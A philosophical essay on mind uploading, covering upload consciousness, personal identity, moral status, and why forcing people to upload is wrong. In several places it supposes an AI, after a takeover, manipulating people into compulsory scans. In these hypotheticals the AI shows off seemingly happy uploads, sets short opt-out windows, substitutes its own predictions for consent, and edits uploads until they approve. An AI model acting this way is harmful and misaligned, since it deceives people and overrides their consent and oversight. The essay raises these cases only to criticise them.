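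Conscious uploads are ruled out only if, given the laws of nature, nothing can be conscious without biological states. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls this fairly strong claim the biological requirement. Few of the facts about brains cited in this debate come close to establishing it. Jaeger weakens his position by allowing that minds could exist in utterly alien chemistries. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that anyone who grants this much flexibility must explain why computer chips are too different.

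Functionalism is also disputed. According to the reply to Seth, only about a third of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted it. Some people accept it for some mental states and doubt it for others. *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on brain emulation, notes that what a belief does seems essential to its being a belief, but that this is much less obvious for the experience of seeing green. If functionalism is true of beliefs but not of experiences, an upload could believe everything the original person believed and still experience nothing.

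### Asking the upload

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* (2014), Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who used to simulate neural networks, doubted that reasoning alone would settle whether an upload would be conscious. He thought researchers would start to learn something relevant once they could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious or in pain.

If asked whether it is conscious, an accurate emulation will give the same answer as the original. When someone says "I am conscious", neurons in their brain drive the muscles that produce the words. An emulation reproduces what those neurons do, so it produces the same words whether or not it feels anything. The answer is good evidence that the emulation is accurate, but it is evidence of consciousness only for someone who already thinks that copying the processes behind the report also copies the experience.

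An upload's report about its experience would be more informative if it were unexpected. If an upload said that colours had disappeared, the engineers would know that they had copied something badly, but they could not conclude from a cheerful report that nothing was missing. A digital duplicate is an AI model trained on a person's data to imitate them. Its reports are even weaker evidence, because it could have learned from that data how people talk about their feelings.

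Chalmers expects that once people's friends and relatives have had some neurons replaced and still behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these partial uploads are conscious. He may well be right about what people will believe, but uploads would behave the same way even if they felt nothing. An AI that wanted to calm people waiting for a compulsory scan could therefore introduce them to seemingly happy uploads of their neighbours, whether or not those uploads were conscious.

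### From consciousness to moral status

Bostrom and Shulman say that a being has moral status if it, or its interests, matter morally to some degree for its own sake. People look after a painting because of what it means to them, but they should avoid kicking a dog because of what that does to the dog. Bostrom and Shulman suggest two principles for digital minds, both of which apply to beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

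- *Substrate non-discrimination*: if two such beings differ only in what they run on, they have the same moral status.
- *Ontogeny non-discrimination*: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

The principle about origins matters for forced uploading because it implies that an upload would count for as much as an equivalent human being, even if somebody made it illegally or it was the ten-thousandth copy.

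The principles may have exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so that pets and babies have a higher status than their own capacities would give them. An upload disowned by its family might lose that extra status. But Warren also thinks that some psychological capacities are enough for moral status by themselves, and an accurate upload of an adult would presumably have them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human came so close to having typical human abilities. By the same reasoning, an upload damaged by a bad scan might have a higher status than its abilities suggest.

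Equal status does not always call for equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that would benefit a younger patient more than an older one. They also suggest that governments might limit the political power of copies produced by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to produce them. That could be sensible, but the copies would lose votes over a crime they did not commit.

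Neither principle helps when people cannot agree whether an upload has any experience. For such cases, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes the principle of assuming the most, which says that people should assume an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, an emulated mouse should get virtual painkillers before a painful experiment, and an emulated person should get the respect that the original was due. Sandberg was more tentative in a 2013 talk, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, where he called this "perhaps" the best assumption.

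Sandberg's rule is about how to treat existing uploads, and it would be dangerous to mistake it for a finding about what they feel. Someone planning to upload a city by force could then argue that the residents have nothing to lose, because everyone has agreed to assume that uploads have the original's mental life.

### Agency without experience

Even an upload that felt nothing would act on the original's plans, bargain, keep promises and object to deletion. *Replication Ethics* (2017) takes the common view that unconscious emulations presumably have no ethical weight, and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain has to agree. On a broadly Kantian view, though, what matters most is the capacity to reason, as *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* points out. A faithful upload would reason as well as the original did. Someone who thinks it is bad to frustrate a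 preference, even one that isn't felt, could also object to deleting an unconscious upload.

The reply to Seth takes this possibility seriously and adds that one of the main arguments for it starts from physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. If experience is one physical process among many, it is harder to explain why that process alone determines who matters morally.

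Such views support some protections better than others. If an upload has no feelings, it doesn't suffer when it screams, but breaking a promise to it or making it work for a cause it rejects still overrides the choices of something that can choose. So agency is a reason to hesitate before deleting an upload that seems to feel nothing. It is much less help to the person the upload replaced. Someone who would have enjoyed another forty years loses those years of experience, even if a program carries out all their plans.

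### Two ways to be wrong

People could treat conscious uploads as objects, to sell or delete as they liked. They could also make the opposite mistake and replace living people with uploads that feel nothing. They could then never find out, because the uploads would still behave like the people they replaced.

To compare these mistakes, imagine 1,000 uploads already running without any protection and 1,000 healthy people whom somebody wants to upload by a destructive scan. Let $p$ be the chance that uploads are conscious. To make the strongest case for forced uploading, assume for now that a conscious upload is the same person as the original and that force does no harm in itself.

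If the rest of a biological life is worth 1, an unconscious upload's existence is worth 0, and a conscious upload's life is worth $b$, then uploading someone has an expected value of $p \times b$, where $p$ is the probability that the upload is conscious. Uploading them is better than leaving them alone only if $b$ is greater than $1/p$.

| Chance that uploads are conscious | Existing uploads: average number of conscious beings left unprotected | Forced uploading: average number of people replaced by something that feels nothing | How good an upload's life must be to break even |
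|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 10 times as good |
| One in three | 333 | 667 | 3 times as good |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 1.1 times as good |

The middle row matches the share of philosophers who accept functionalism. This share is a convenient anchor, but it doesn't measure the probability that functionalism is true, and some people who reject functionalism still think machines could be conscious. The averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. If all the uploads are of the same type and quality, probably either all or none are conscious, so "333" means a one-in-three chance of 1,000 victims.

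Suppose that protecting an upload uses up a hundredth of the value of a life, and that an unprotected conscious upload loses the value of a whole life. Protecting all 1,000 uploads then uses up the value of ten lives. Even if the chance that they are conscious is only 10 per cent, protection saves the value of 100 lives on average. Protection is worth providing whenever that chance is above 1 per cent.

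Seth worries that concern for machines that only seem conscious will divert concern from beings who need it. Protections that take more from others do require a higher chance of consciousness to justify them. If protecting an upload used up half the value of a life, the chance that the upload was conscious would have to be above 50 per cent. But basic protections, such as not tormenting or erasing uploads, should take much less than that.

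The case against forcing healthy people to upload depends more on how likely an upload is to be conscious and how good its life would be. If the chance of consciousness is one in three, life as an upload would have to be three times as good as biological life just to break even. At 90 per cent, a modest improvement would be enough, so a confident functionalist who expected wonderful digital lives could calculate that forced uploading has the higher expected value. Later estimates of how much welfare a digital mind could have will raise that value further.

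However, the sum leaves out the option of waiting. Healthy people who remain biological can still upload later, when researchers may understand consciousness better, but nobody can reverse a destructive scan. Someone who waits ten years risks missing ten years of a better life, while someone who uploads early will never experience anything again if uploads turn out to feel nothing.

Protecting uploads because they might be conscious is therefore consistent with refusing to force anyone to become one because they might not be. The same one-in-three chance that uploads are conscious would give someone good reason to do both.

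The argument for waiting is weaker for a patient who will die within the hour. If the upload feels nothing, that patient has lost less than an hour of experience, and the decision depends mainly on what they would have wanted. A non-destructive scan would not replace anyone, but whoever made the copy would still be responsible for a new being that might be able to suffer.

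## Would the uploaded person survive?

The calculation in the last section assumed that a conscious upload is the same person as the original. From here on we still assume that uploads are conscious, but whether any of them is the original person is an open question. An upload could wake up cheerful, remember the original's childhood and love the original's children, and still be a new person whose life began after the scan killed the original.

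"The same" can mean exactly alike, or it can mean one and the same thing. Two copies of today's newspaper are the same only in the first sense. Survival concerns the second, which philosophers call numerical identity, so the question is whether the person before the scan and the upload after it are one person or two. When people say that a friend is "not the same person" since an accident, they mean that she has changed, not that she no longer exists.

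### Four views of survival

Animalism is the view that each of us is a living animal and lasts as long as that animal does. Eric Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that people are material things, and that a material thing can replace its matter bit by bit, as living bodies do, but cannot survive losing all of it at once. A scan transmits only information, so it can no more move a person into a computer than a telegraph can send a shoe or a dog. The animal stays where it was scanned, whether or not the scan kills it.

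Brain transplants are a problem for animalists. If surgeons moved Ann's brain into Bob's empty skull, most people would say that Ann had a new body. An animalist has to say that Bob has a new brain and Ann now has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that animalists generally admit this objection has force, but think their opponents have a worse problem. If a person is not an animal, then wherever there is a person there seem to be two thinkers, the person and an animal with the same brain and the same thoughts, and neither could tell which one it was.

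Most philosophers who have written on personal survival since the early twentieth century prefer to explain it by psychological continuity, the chain of memory, character and intention that links a person's earlier and later selves. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but forget a library fine that she paid as a student and still remembered as a lawyer. If direct memory decided identity, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman, which is impossible. Psychological theorists therefore require only an overlapping chain, in which each day's mental states largely cause the next day's. An accurate upload continues the chain if causation through a scanner and a hard disk counts. Sydney Shoemaker thought such copying could move a person to a new body, and Peter Unger denied it.

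Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as their closest continuer, the later being most closely related to them, provided that it is close enough and no other being is equally close. Derek Parfit argued that people have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with them, and that it doesn't matter whether this person is also numerically identical to them.

| View | Destructive scan | Copy beside a living original | Gradual replacement |
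|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | The person dies | The original survives and the upload is someone new | The person lasts only as long as the living body does |
| Psychological continuity | The person survives, if copying is the right kind of cause | Both have a claim, so the view needs an extra rule | The person survives |
| Closest continuer | The person survives as the upload | The person survives as the biological original | The person survives |
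| Parfit | What matters continues in the upload | What matters continues in both | What matters continues |

### One original, two uploads

Suppose a technician scans Dana destructively and runs the result on two computers. Both uploads remember Dana's life and got their memories from her in the same way. If both were Dana, they would be the same person as each other. But there are two of them, since they can disagree and someone can delete one while the other carries on. So they cannot both be Dana, and neither has a better claim to be her.

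It seems to follow that neither upload is Dana. But switching on the second computer did nothing to the first, so if the first upload is not Dana, it is hard to see how it could have been Dana had the second never been switched on. Olson calls this the branching problem, and it casts doubt on every view on which psychological continuity is enough for survival.

The usual solution is a rule against branching: a later person is Dana only if nobody else at that time is equally continuous with her. Dana would then survive if the technician made one upload but die if the technician made two. The rule has even odder results when the scan is harmless. Her living brain and the upload would both be continuous with her, so neither would be Dana, and the scan would end her existence even though her brain kept working normally. Olson points out that Martians could be scanning any of us now, in which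 case we might cease to exist without anybody noticing.

Someone who thinks people can survive uploading could add that the original body remains the person whenever it is still alive. Most people want that answer, but Olson asks why bodily continuity should matter only in this case if people can survive an ordinary upload without it. Nozick's theory also makes survival depend on what other people do. Chalmers describes a preserved brain that technicians upload and later revive. If the upload was the closest continuer until the brain woke up, the technicians could apparently end the upload's claim to be the original person by reviving the brain.

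David Lewis avoided making one person identical to two by changing the number of people. He held that if Dana is going to branch, there were two people all along, who shared a body and every thought until the scan separated them, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. The difficulty is that the number of people in a room now depends on what somebody does later. If a company eventually runs a thousand uploads of one engineer, there were already a thousand people at her desk before the scan. Lewis's solution also usually goes with a disputed theory that people are spread out through time, with yesterday's Dana and today's as different parts of her.

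Parfit accepted that a person who branches is identical to neither branch, but denied that this was bad for the person. Suppose surgeons could transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body. If only one half were going to survive, the patient would have what they wanted. It would be perverse to hope for the destruction of the other half just so that there would be only one continuation. Having two may be inconvenient, but it is very different from having none.

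Michael Cerullo goes further and argues that the original's consciousness continues in both branches. His main evidence comes from epilepsy patients. Some people who lose either the left or the right half of the brain appear to carry on as themselves. When surgeons instead cut the main connection between the halves, Cerullo thinks two conscious selves result, each with as good a claim to be the patient as it would have had if the other half had been removed. He concludes that a stream of consciousness continues in any new mind that starts with at least half of the original's psychological structure.

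Philosophers dispute whether these operations produce two selves. Cerullo also escapes the contradiction only by giving up the demand for numerical identity, which leaves him close to Parfit. He adds that someone about to branch can look forward to waking up as the upload. He recommends destructive scans over harmless ones, because a harmless scan leaves behind a biological branch that will eventually die. This is poor advice for a healthy person, because two continuations are no worse than one, as Parfit's patient could see, and the biological one might have had forty good years.

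### Copies and originals

Olson's second puzzle needs only one upload at a time. Imagine that someone scanned the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica about his work, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back, to attract visitors. Both societies would load the same file onto the same kind of computer. If uploading can bring a person back, the British society seems to have no way to get a mere replica.

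A believer in uploading could avoid the puzzle by saying that a person is a pattern of information. Both societies would then have Wittgenstein, and Dana's two uploads would be one person, as two paperbacks can be the same novel. Pete Mandik has defended a version of this idea. *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, which he wrote with Susan Schneider, sets it against her view that a mind cannot be a program because a program, like an equation, is abstract. It has no location, causes nothing and never changes, whereas a mind has one thought after another. Schneider allows that a mind might be a running instance of a program, but an instance is a physical thing, and running the same program elsewhere makes another instance. Olson makes much the same objection to patterns. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can preserve a person only if minds are abstract,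 so anyone who rejects that idea should give up on surviving as an upload.

In their joint essay, Schneider and Mandik also discuss Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has a brain tumour and pays for a non-destructive upload. The copy is perfect, but Jake wakes up on the operating table, still in his dying body. They think he should have expected this, because ordinary objects travel along a continuous path through space, and Jake's brain never went anywhere. The upload contains none of his matter. Technicians could also download it into several androids at once, and at most one of them could be Jake.

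These objections work well if people are objects like brains or coffee cups. A psychological theorist denies that they are, and thinks a person can outlast the object that currently supports them. Jake's disappointment doesn't refute the theorist either, since the upload would have woken up delighted, with an equally vivid memory of lying down for the scan. Still, Jake's case makes a destructive scan look much less inviting. If destroying his brain a week after the copying would kill him, it is fair to ask why he would survive having it destroyed during the copying.

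### All at once or bit by bit

Chalmers turns that thought into an argument for pessimism. Suppose a harmless scan of Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would naturally keep Dave's house and friends, so DigiDave is not Dave. But a destructive scan produces DigiDave in the same way, so he is not Dave in that case either, even though the original has died.

Chalmers argues for optimism by returning to the gradual replacement he used to defend functionalism, now with 1 per cent of Dave's brain replaced each month. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month, and if he survives each month, he survives all hundred. The same replacement could take hours or minutes, with Dave conscious throughout, and there seems to be no speed at which it becomes fatal. Replacing the whole brain in an instant is the limit of this process, so Dave should survive that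 too.

The arguments have opposite conclusions about instant destructive uploading, so at least one of them must fail. Chalmers thinks the best answer to the pessimist is to treat a harmless scan as a branching, in which Dave survives as both beings in the sense that Parfit cared about. He thinks the best answer to the optimist is that the intermediate stages of a gradual replacement may be what allows a person to survive. He instinctively leans towards optimism, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival and would happily choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

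Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, tries to explain why the intermediate stages would matter. He is answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who deny that speed makes any difference. They calculate that replacing a brain at a thousand neurons a second would take about a thousand days, and they see no plausible point between that speed and instant replacement at which the person would stop surviving. Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary things. He argues that a tree is still the same tree after replacing its cells over the years, but that swapping every cell at once would create a new tree. He thinks this is because a lasting object has to cause its own continued existence. During gradual replacement, most of the brain is still there to keep the whole going while each new part becomes part of it, whereas instant replacement leaves nothing of the old brain to do that.

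The lack of a sharp boundary is a weak objection to Weber, since some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. A more serious question is whether a person has to persist in the way a tree does. The scanned brain causes the upload's mental states through a recording. Weber thinks a causal link that leaves the object and returns through a machine is not enough for survival, while many psychological theorists would accept it.

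Gradual replacement also makes Olson's puzzles harder to construct, because each new part is attached to one particular living brain and there is no file to run twice. But nobody knows how to do it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes a possible compromise, proposed by the researcher Watanabe, in which an artificial half-brain would be joined to a living half until consciousness spanned both, but this is also far beyond present technology. The destructive scan could arrive first, though it has the weakest claim to preserving the person.

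### What philosophers say

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed English-speaking philosophers around the world on 100 questions, and 1,785 took part. One question was whether a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,016 philosophers answered it. About 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and 19 per cent gave some other answer.

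The result reflects doubts about both identity and consciousness, because someone who thinks an upload would feel nothing will also say that the person has died. A question about teleporters comes closer to isolating identity. The machine scans a traveller, destroys the body, and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. Because the copy is flesh and blood, hardly anyone doubts that it is conscious. Of 1,575 respondents, 35 per cent said the traveller survives and 40 per cent said the traveller dies, a much more even split.

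How people answer depends heavily on their theory of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey, from 2009, supporters of a psychological view favoured survival in the teleporter by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70 per cent to 12. A survey can't settle which theory is true, but anyone who is nearly certain that uploading is survival, or that it is death, disagrees with many people who have thought hard about the question.

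### The survival gamble

Consider a healthy woman who expects to live another 40 years. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her upload would be conscious. If it is conscious, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would be her, which is roughly how philosophers who took a side divided over the teleporter. A destructive scan then has three possible outcomes:

- a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) that she wakes up as the upload
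- a 40 per cent chance that she dies and somebody else wakes up with her memories
- a 20 per cent chance that she dies and nobody wakes up at all

If she cares only about her own future, and a year as an upload is as good as a biological year, the scan is worth 0.4 × $T$ years to her, where $T$ is how long the upload will live. Refusing is worth the biological years she has left.

| Her situation | Years left if she refuses | The upload must live longer than |
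|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 | 100 years |
| Terminally ill | 2 | 5 years |
| Certain to die today | 0 | no minimum |

The upload is the same in every row, and so is her 40 per cent chance of surviving the scan. The rows differ in how much she gives up to take that chance. If she is healthy, the scan exposes her to a 60 per cent risk of death when she was in no danger, whereas if she is about to die anyway, she gives up almost nothing for a 40 per cent chance of survival. Her main reason to refuse would then be the life that awaited the upload. If somebody might keep it in misery, a quick death could be better, and the misery would matter even if the upload were not her.

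If an upload could live for a thousand years, a 40 per cent chance of surviving the scan is worth 400 expected years, even to the healthy woman. She may decide to accept that bet, but she may also reasonably refuse a 60 per cent chance of death whatever the prize, or wait for a gradual method that she trusts more. Schneider and Mandik describe a cautious person, who will not move from brain to silicon without confirmation that consciousness survives, and a person with what Mandik calls "metaphysical daring", who bets that it does and may gain a great deal. Mandik adds that the daring could come to outnumber the cautious, because they will make more copies of themselves. Their greater numbers would not be evidence that anyone had survived the copying.

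The 50 per cent figure also depends on there being a fact, unknown to her, about whether the upload is her. If Parfit is right, she doesn't need to answer that question, because a conscious upload that is continuous with her contains what matters. Her chance of a good outcome then rises to 80 per cent, and the upload needs to live only 50 years for the healthy woman to break even. If she accepts animalism, her chance falls to zero, and no length of life would make uploading worthwhile. Two people with the same prospects and medical advice could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

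### One bet for everybody

When people choose for themselves, those who expect to survive can upload and the others can stay as they are. Forced uploading applies one answer to everyone. If a system scans eight billion people by the same method, and the woman's estimates are right, the expected number of survivors is 3.2 billion.

The average is misleading here, as it is for the chance that uploads are conscious, because any error about identity would apply to everyone. If people are animals, a destructive scan kills every one of them. There is a 40 per cent chance that everybody survives, a 40 per cent chance that eight billion new people replace the eight billion who died, and a 20 per cent chance that no one is conscious any more. Using several scanning methods would spread the risk a little, but not if they all destroyed the brain and the theory behind them was wrong.

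Suppose instead that only a quarter of humanity volunteered to be uploaded. If the volunteers were wrong to think they would survive, two billion people would die, but six billion would still be alive. If everyone were forced to upload, the same mistake would kill all eight billion.

If people did not survive uploading, no one would discover the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duplicating machine that makes its user briefly unconscious and then leaves two people in indistinguishable boxes. Both remember stepping in and believe they are the original, and neither can tell from memory whether they are right. Every upload would be in a similar position.

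A superintelligent system might claim to have settled the philosophical question of survival before uploading anyone. Schneider and Mandik imagine enhanced beings who insist that the answers to the old problems of mind are obvious, but whose explanations sound like gibberish to everyone else. Unenhanced people cannot tell whether these beings are right or their thinking is flawed. People facing a compulsory scan would have even less reason for trust, because a system trying to get them scanned would tell them they would survive, whether or not that was true.

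## What is wrong with uploading someone without consent?

Suppose the system is right that uploads are conscious, that people survive the scan, and that their lives afterward are better. Most people would still object to being strapped down and scanned. Death is only one of the possible wrongs, so it helps to consider each separately.

### Five possible wrongs

The most obvious wrong is that uploading may kill the person. A destructive scan kills the original unless the upload is the same person, and nobody knows whether it is. According to Live Science, even a voluntary scan of this kind would be like assisted suicide with unknown odds of success. A forced scan imposes that risk on someone who didn't agree to it.

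A scan can also invade the body. Doctors need permission to touch a patient even when the touch is safe and beneficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts examining a man's testicles for cancer without asking, which is a serious offence, with studying a mole on his cheek from across the desk, which may be no offence at all. Opening someone's skull to scan their brain without consent is worse than either. A scanner that worked from a distance, if anyone could build one, might be more like looking at the mole.

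But that scanner would take the contents of a mind, including passwords, grudges and whatever friends had said in confidence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy just by thinking, if it used their public behaviour to build a detailed model of their inner thoughts. An upload would be a far better model, and whoever held it could question it. *When "I" becomes "We"*, a paper on linking brains electronically, treats extracting information from a brain as a privacy and consent problem separate from any risk of altering the brain.

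If the upload is a new person, its maker may have created a captive. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers because she will be useful. The company keeps her in a virtual environment and monitors her thoughts. Bradley and Saad argue that this confinement wrongs her, just as imprisonment would wrong an innocent human, because she has done nothing to deserve it.

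Forced uploading also overrides a person's choice about what to become. Someone may want to grow old in a body, die when it does, or wait twenty years to see how the first uploads fare.

Which wrongs occur depends on the case:

| Person uploaded | Killing | Invading the body | Taking the mind's contents | Creating a captive | Overriding a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who refuses | Yes, unless they survive as the upload | Yes | Yes | If the uploader keeps control | Yes |
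| Someone copied in secret | No, the original lives on | Perhaps not, if the scan works from a distance | Yes | If the uploader keeps control | Yes, they never got to choose |
| Someone who cannot answer | Yes, unless they survive or had already died | Yes, unless an emergency excuses it | Yes, unless an emergency excuses it | If the uploader keeps control | Depends on what they would have wanted |
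| Someone pressured into agreeing | Yes, unless they survive as the upload | Yes, because the agreement is not valid | Yes, for the same reason | If the uploader keeps control | Yes, though it looks like a choice |

If the person survives, killing is no longer one of the wrongs, and if the uploader then sets them free, neither is captivity. The other three wrongs remain, however pleasant the new life is. Medical ethics already recognizes that overriding a refusal can be wrong even when the outcome is good. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe they must refuse blood but don't believe a forced transfusion would damn them. A doctor who forced one on such a patient would have acted impermissibly, even if the patient ended up alive, healthy and, by their own beliefs, spiritually unharmed.

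Benefits don't generally cancel wrongs between people either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that he could not justify punching a colleague by saying he had once supported her pay rise. He might compensate her afterwards, but he would still have wronged her.

### Proxies and presumptions

Some people cannot consent and others will refuse, so anyone planning to upload a population would look for a substitute for consent. When patients cannot decide, doctors turn to instructions the patient left or to a proxy, such as a relative. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, extends the use of proxies to minds that do not exist yet. It proposes that a guardian or an ethics committee could consent for them, as parents consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, so long as the guardian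 has the new mind's interests at heart and is not mainly concerned with the experiment's success.

That condition disqualifies the uploader. It also makes some relatives doubtful proxies, since a widow who wants her husband back is not thinking only about what he would have wanted. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which is about digital duplicates of Holocaust survivors, leaves open whether next of kin may consent on behalf of the dead. A proxy has no authority over a competent adult who can answer. Parents have no reason to decide now for a healthy infant, who will be able to answer in twenty years.

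Emergency doctors treat unconscious strangers on the presumption that they would agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this presumption makes sense as a guess about what the patient would have said. Doctors can make that guess because nothing suggests that this patient would refuse, and most people would accept. Almost everybody wants a transfusion that will save them, but nobody can say the same of uploading. In the PhilPapers survey, twice as many philosophers regarded uploading as death as regarded it as survival.

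Some people defend presuming that the dead agreed to donate their organs unless they opted out, as long as opting out was easy, because the donor has little left to lose and the recipient may gain years of life. An AI that gave humanity only a few days to opt out of scanning would take far more from anyone who missed the announcement than organ donation takes from the dead.

### What people would accept on reflection

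A more ambitious substitute is consent on reflection, which depends on what people would accept if they were informed and had time to think, whatever they have actually said. Greenblatt uses this standard to count deaths in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts a forced upload as a death unless the person would, on reflection, be fine with both the upload and what happened afterwards, so someone who would welcome the scan but hate the life that followed still counts as dead. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of what it had done, he would count that as killing them too.

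It is sensible not to count a patient as a casualty if they wake as an upload and would always have wanted to. But this rule doesn't make it permissible to upload people without consent, and Greenblatt doesn't claim that it does. Uploading someone without consent can wrong them even if it leaves them no worse off, just as a burglar wrongs a homeowner by breaking in even if he leaves more money than he takes.

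To use the rule as permission to upload people, someone would have to judge what each person would accept. After a takeover, the AI that wants to scan people may be the only one able to predict the considered opinions of all eight billion. Nobody could check its predictions, and they would depend heavily on its own philosophy. An informed person would presumably know whether people survive uploading, so an AI that believed in psychological continuity would predict that many informed people would say yes, while an AI that accepted animalism would predict that they would say no. The AI would also have to decide how long these hypothetical people reflected and which arguments they heard first.

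Even a perfect prediction of what someone would choose might not be enough to settle whether uploading them is wrong. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares two patients who need blood but would refuse it. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to who she is. The other is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks that if both arrive unconscious, doctors may treat the anxious man, but treating the believer would be an attack on her self. What people would accept matters here because it shows whether a treatment fits their deepest commitments. Enoch calls this side of autonomy non-alienation.

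The other side is sovereignty, or having the last word. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter refusing to pass it for the sake of his health. She is overruling him on something that is his to decide, even though she threatens nothing he deeply cares about. Once he has said what he wants, what he would have said under other conditions is irrelevant.

This implies that a comatose patient who had only ever feared the machine is a better candidate for uploading than one who believed that God meant her to have a body. But if either of them is awake and refuses, predicting that they would later agree does not make the scan a way of respecting their decision. Enoch does not think sovereignty always takes priority, and he is unsure whether doctors may sometimes treat the frightened man against his will. But he does think it takes priority for sex, where what someone would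 have agreed to cannot excuse ignoring a refusal. A destructive scan irreversibly takes a person's whole body, so it seems much closer to the sex case than to the salt case.

Enoch's best example in favor of overriding an objection is a walker about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who doesn't share the walker's language grabs them, and this seems fine even though the walker objects. But the bystander only has to hold on until an interpreter arrives, and the walker can then decide, whereas a destructive scan can't be undone. If someone who refuses to be uploaded has misunderstood the facts, the bridge case supports delaying the scan and explaining the facts to them.

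### Putting it to a vote

A vote at least relies on what people say, and it may also produce good answers. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right. If each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

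People voting on uploading would not form their views independently, because they would have heard the same arguments, possibly from the same AI. There is also no single right answer to whether a digital life is worth having, since that depends on what each person cares about. Even if the majority were right, that would not settle who may decide, just as a competent patient can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends.

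Governments impose some health measures without asking each citizen, such as changing traffic rules, banning smoking in bars and, in an emergency, confining people to an area. Most of these measures protect other people or change the surroundings, and none replaces anybody's body. Refusing a scan, unlike breaking quarantine, doesn't risk infecting anyone. A majority could reasonably vote to build scanners for volunteers, but if 90 per cent of the world voted to upload everyone, they would be overruling about 800 million people on what happened to their own bodies.

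### When the upload says it is glad

Even for ordinary patients, Enoch rejects the argument that a procedure did no harm if the patient is glad of it afterwards. He thinks the transfusion wronged his Christian Scientist more than it wronged the man who feared needles, even if she was perfectly happy afterwards to have had it. The same objection would apply to an uploader who scanned people first and asked them later, even if they all said they were glad.

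An upload's later approval is still evidence of how it feels, provided nobody has tampered with it. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of someone who refused should wake up furious, though it might change its mind after a few good months. If a billion people who had refused all woke up delighted, the most likely explanation would be that someone had edited them.

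To see how much editing weakens the evidence, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an unedited upload would be glad to have been uploaded. Glad uploads always say so, and one in ten unhappy uploads also claims to be glad, perhaps out of fear. If nobody can edit the upload, hearing it approve should raise the outsider's confidence to 91 per cent. If the uploader instead edits nine out of ten unhappy uploads until they approve, 91 per cent of those who were originally unhappy will say they are glad, and the same statement should raise the outsider's confidence only to 52 per cent.

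Emma's sincerity is no safeguard. Her makers adjust her until she deeply holds the values they want and feels that those values are her own, so she would pass any test for lying. Bostrom and Shulman propose a better safeguard, in which a saved earlier state of a digital mind reviews the effects of an edit and can veto it. If someone refused to be uploaded, their unedited scan would be well suited to this role. But the uploader probably controls the saved states too, and could edit the scan or never run it. Gizmodo also quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation could have rights and yet be unable to express its wishes.

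### Can anyone know what they are agreeing to?

If consent has to be informed, even an eager volunteer may be unable to give it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is marvellous, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and a human can't learn from them what it is like. Uploading could be this kind of experience. A volunteer can't find out beforehand what it is like to run at ten times normal speed, or whether she will still want the things she wants now.

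Medicine faces milder versions of this problem, because patients often fail to grasp what a treatment will be like, however well a doctor explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of reply. Some philosophers think consent is valid if the doctor has disclosed the available information, deceived nobody and given the patient a fair chance to understand. Others think it is valid if patients know they understand the treatment poorly and choose it anyway.

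Both replies can work for uploading. Nobody can tell a volunteer what being uploaded will be like, but a technician can tell her that experts disagree about whether she will survive or whether the upload will feel anything. She can weigh this uncertainty, as people do when they decide to have a first child. She should get a fuller explanation than patients get for a routine operation, because doctors require better-informed consent for riskier and less reversible procedures.

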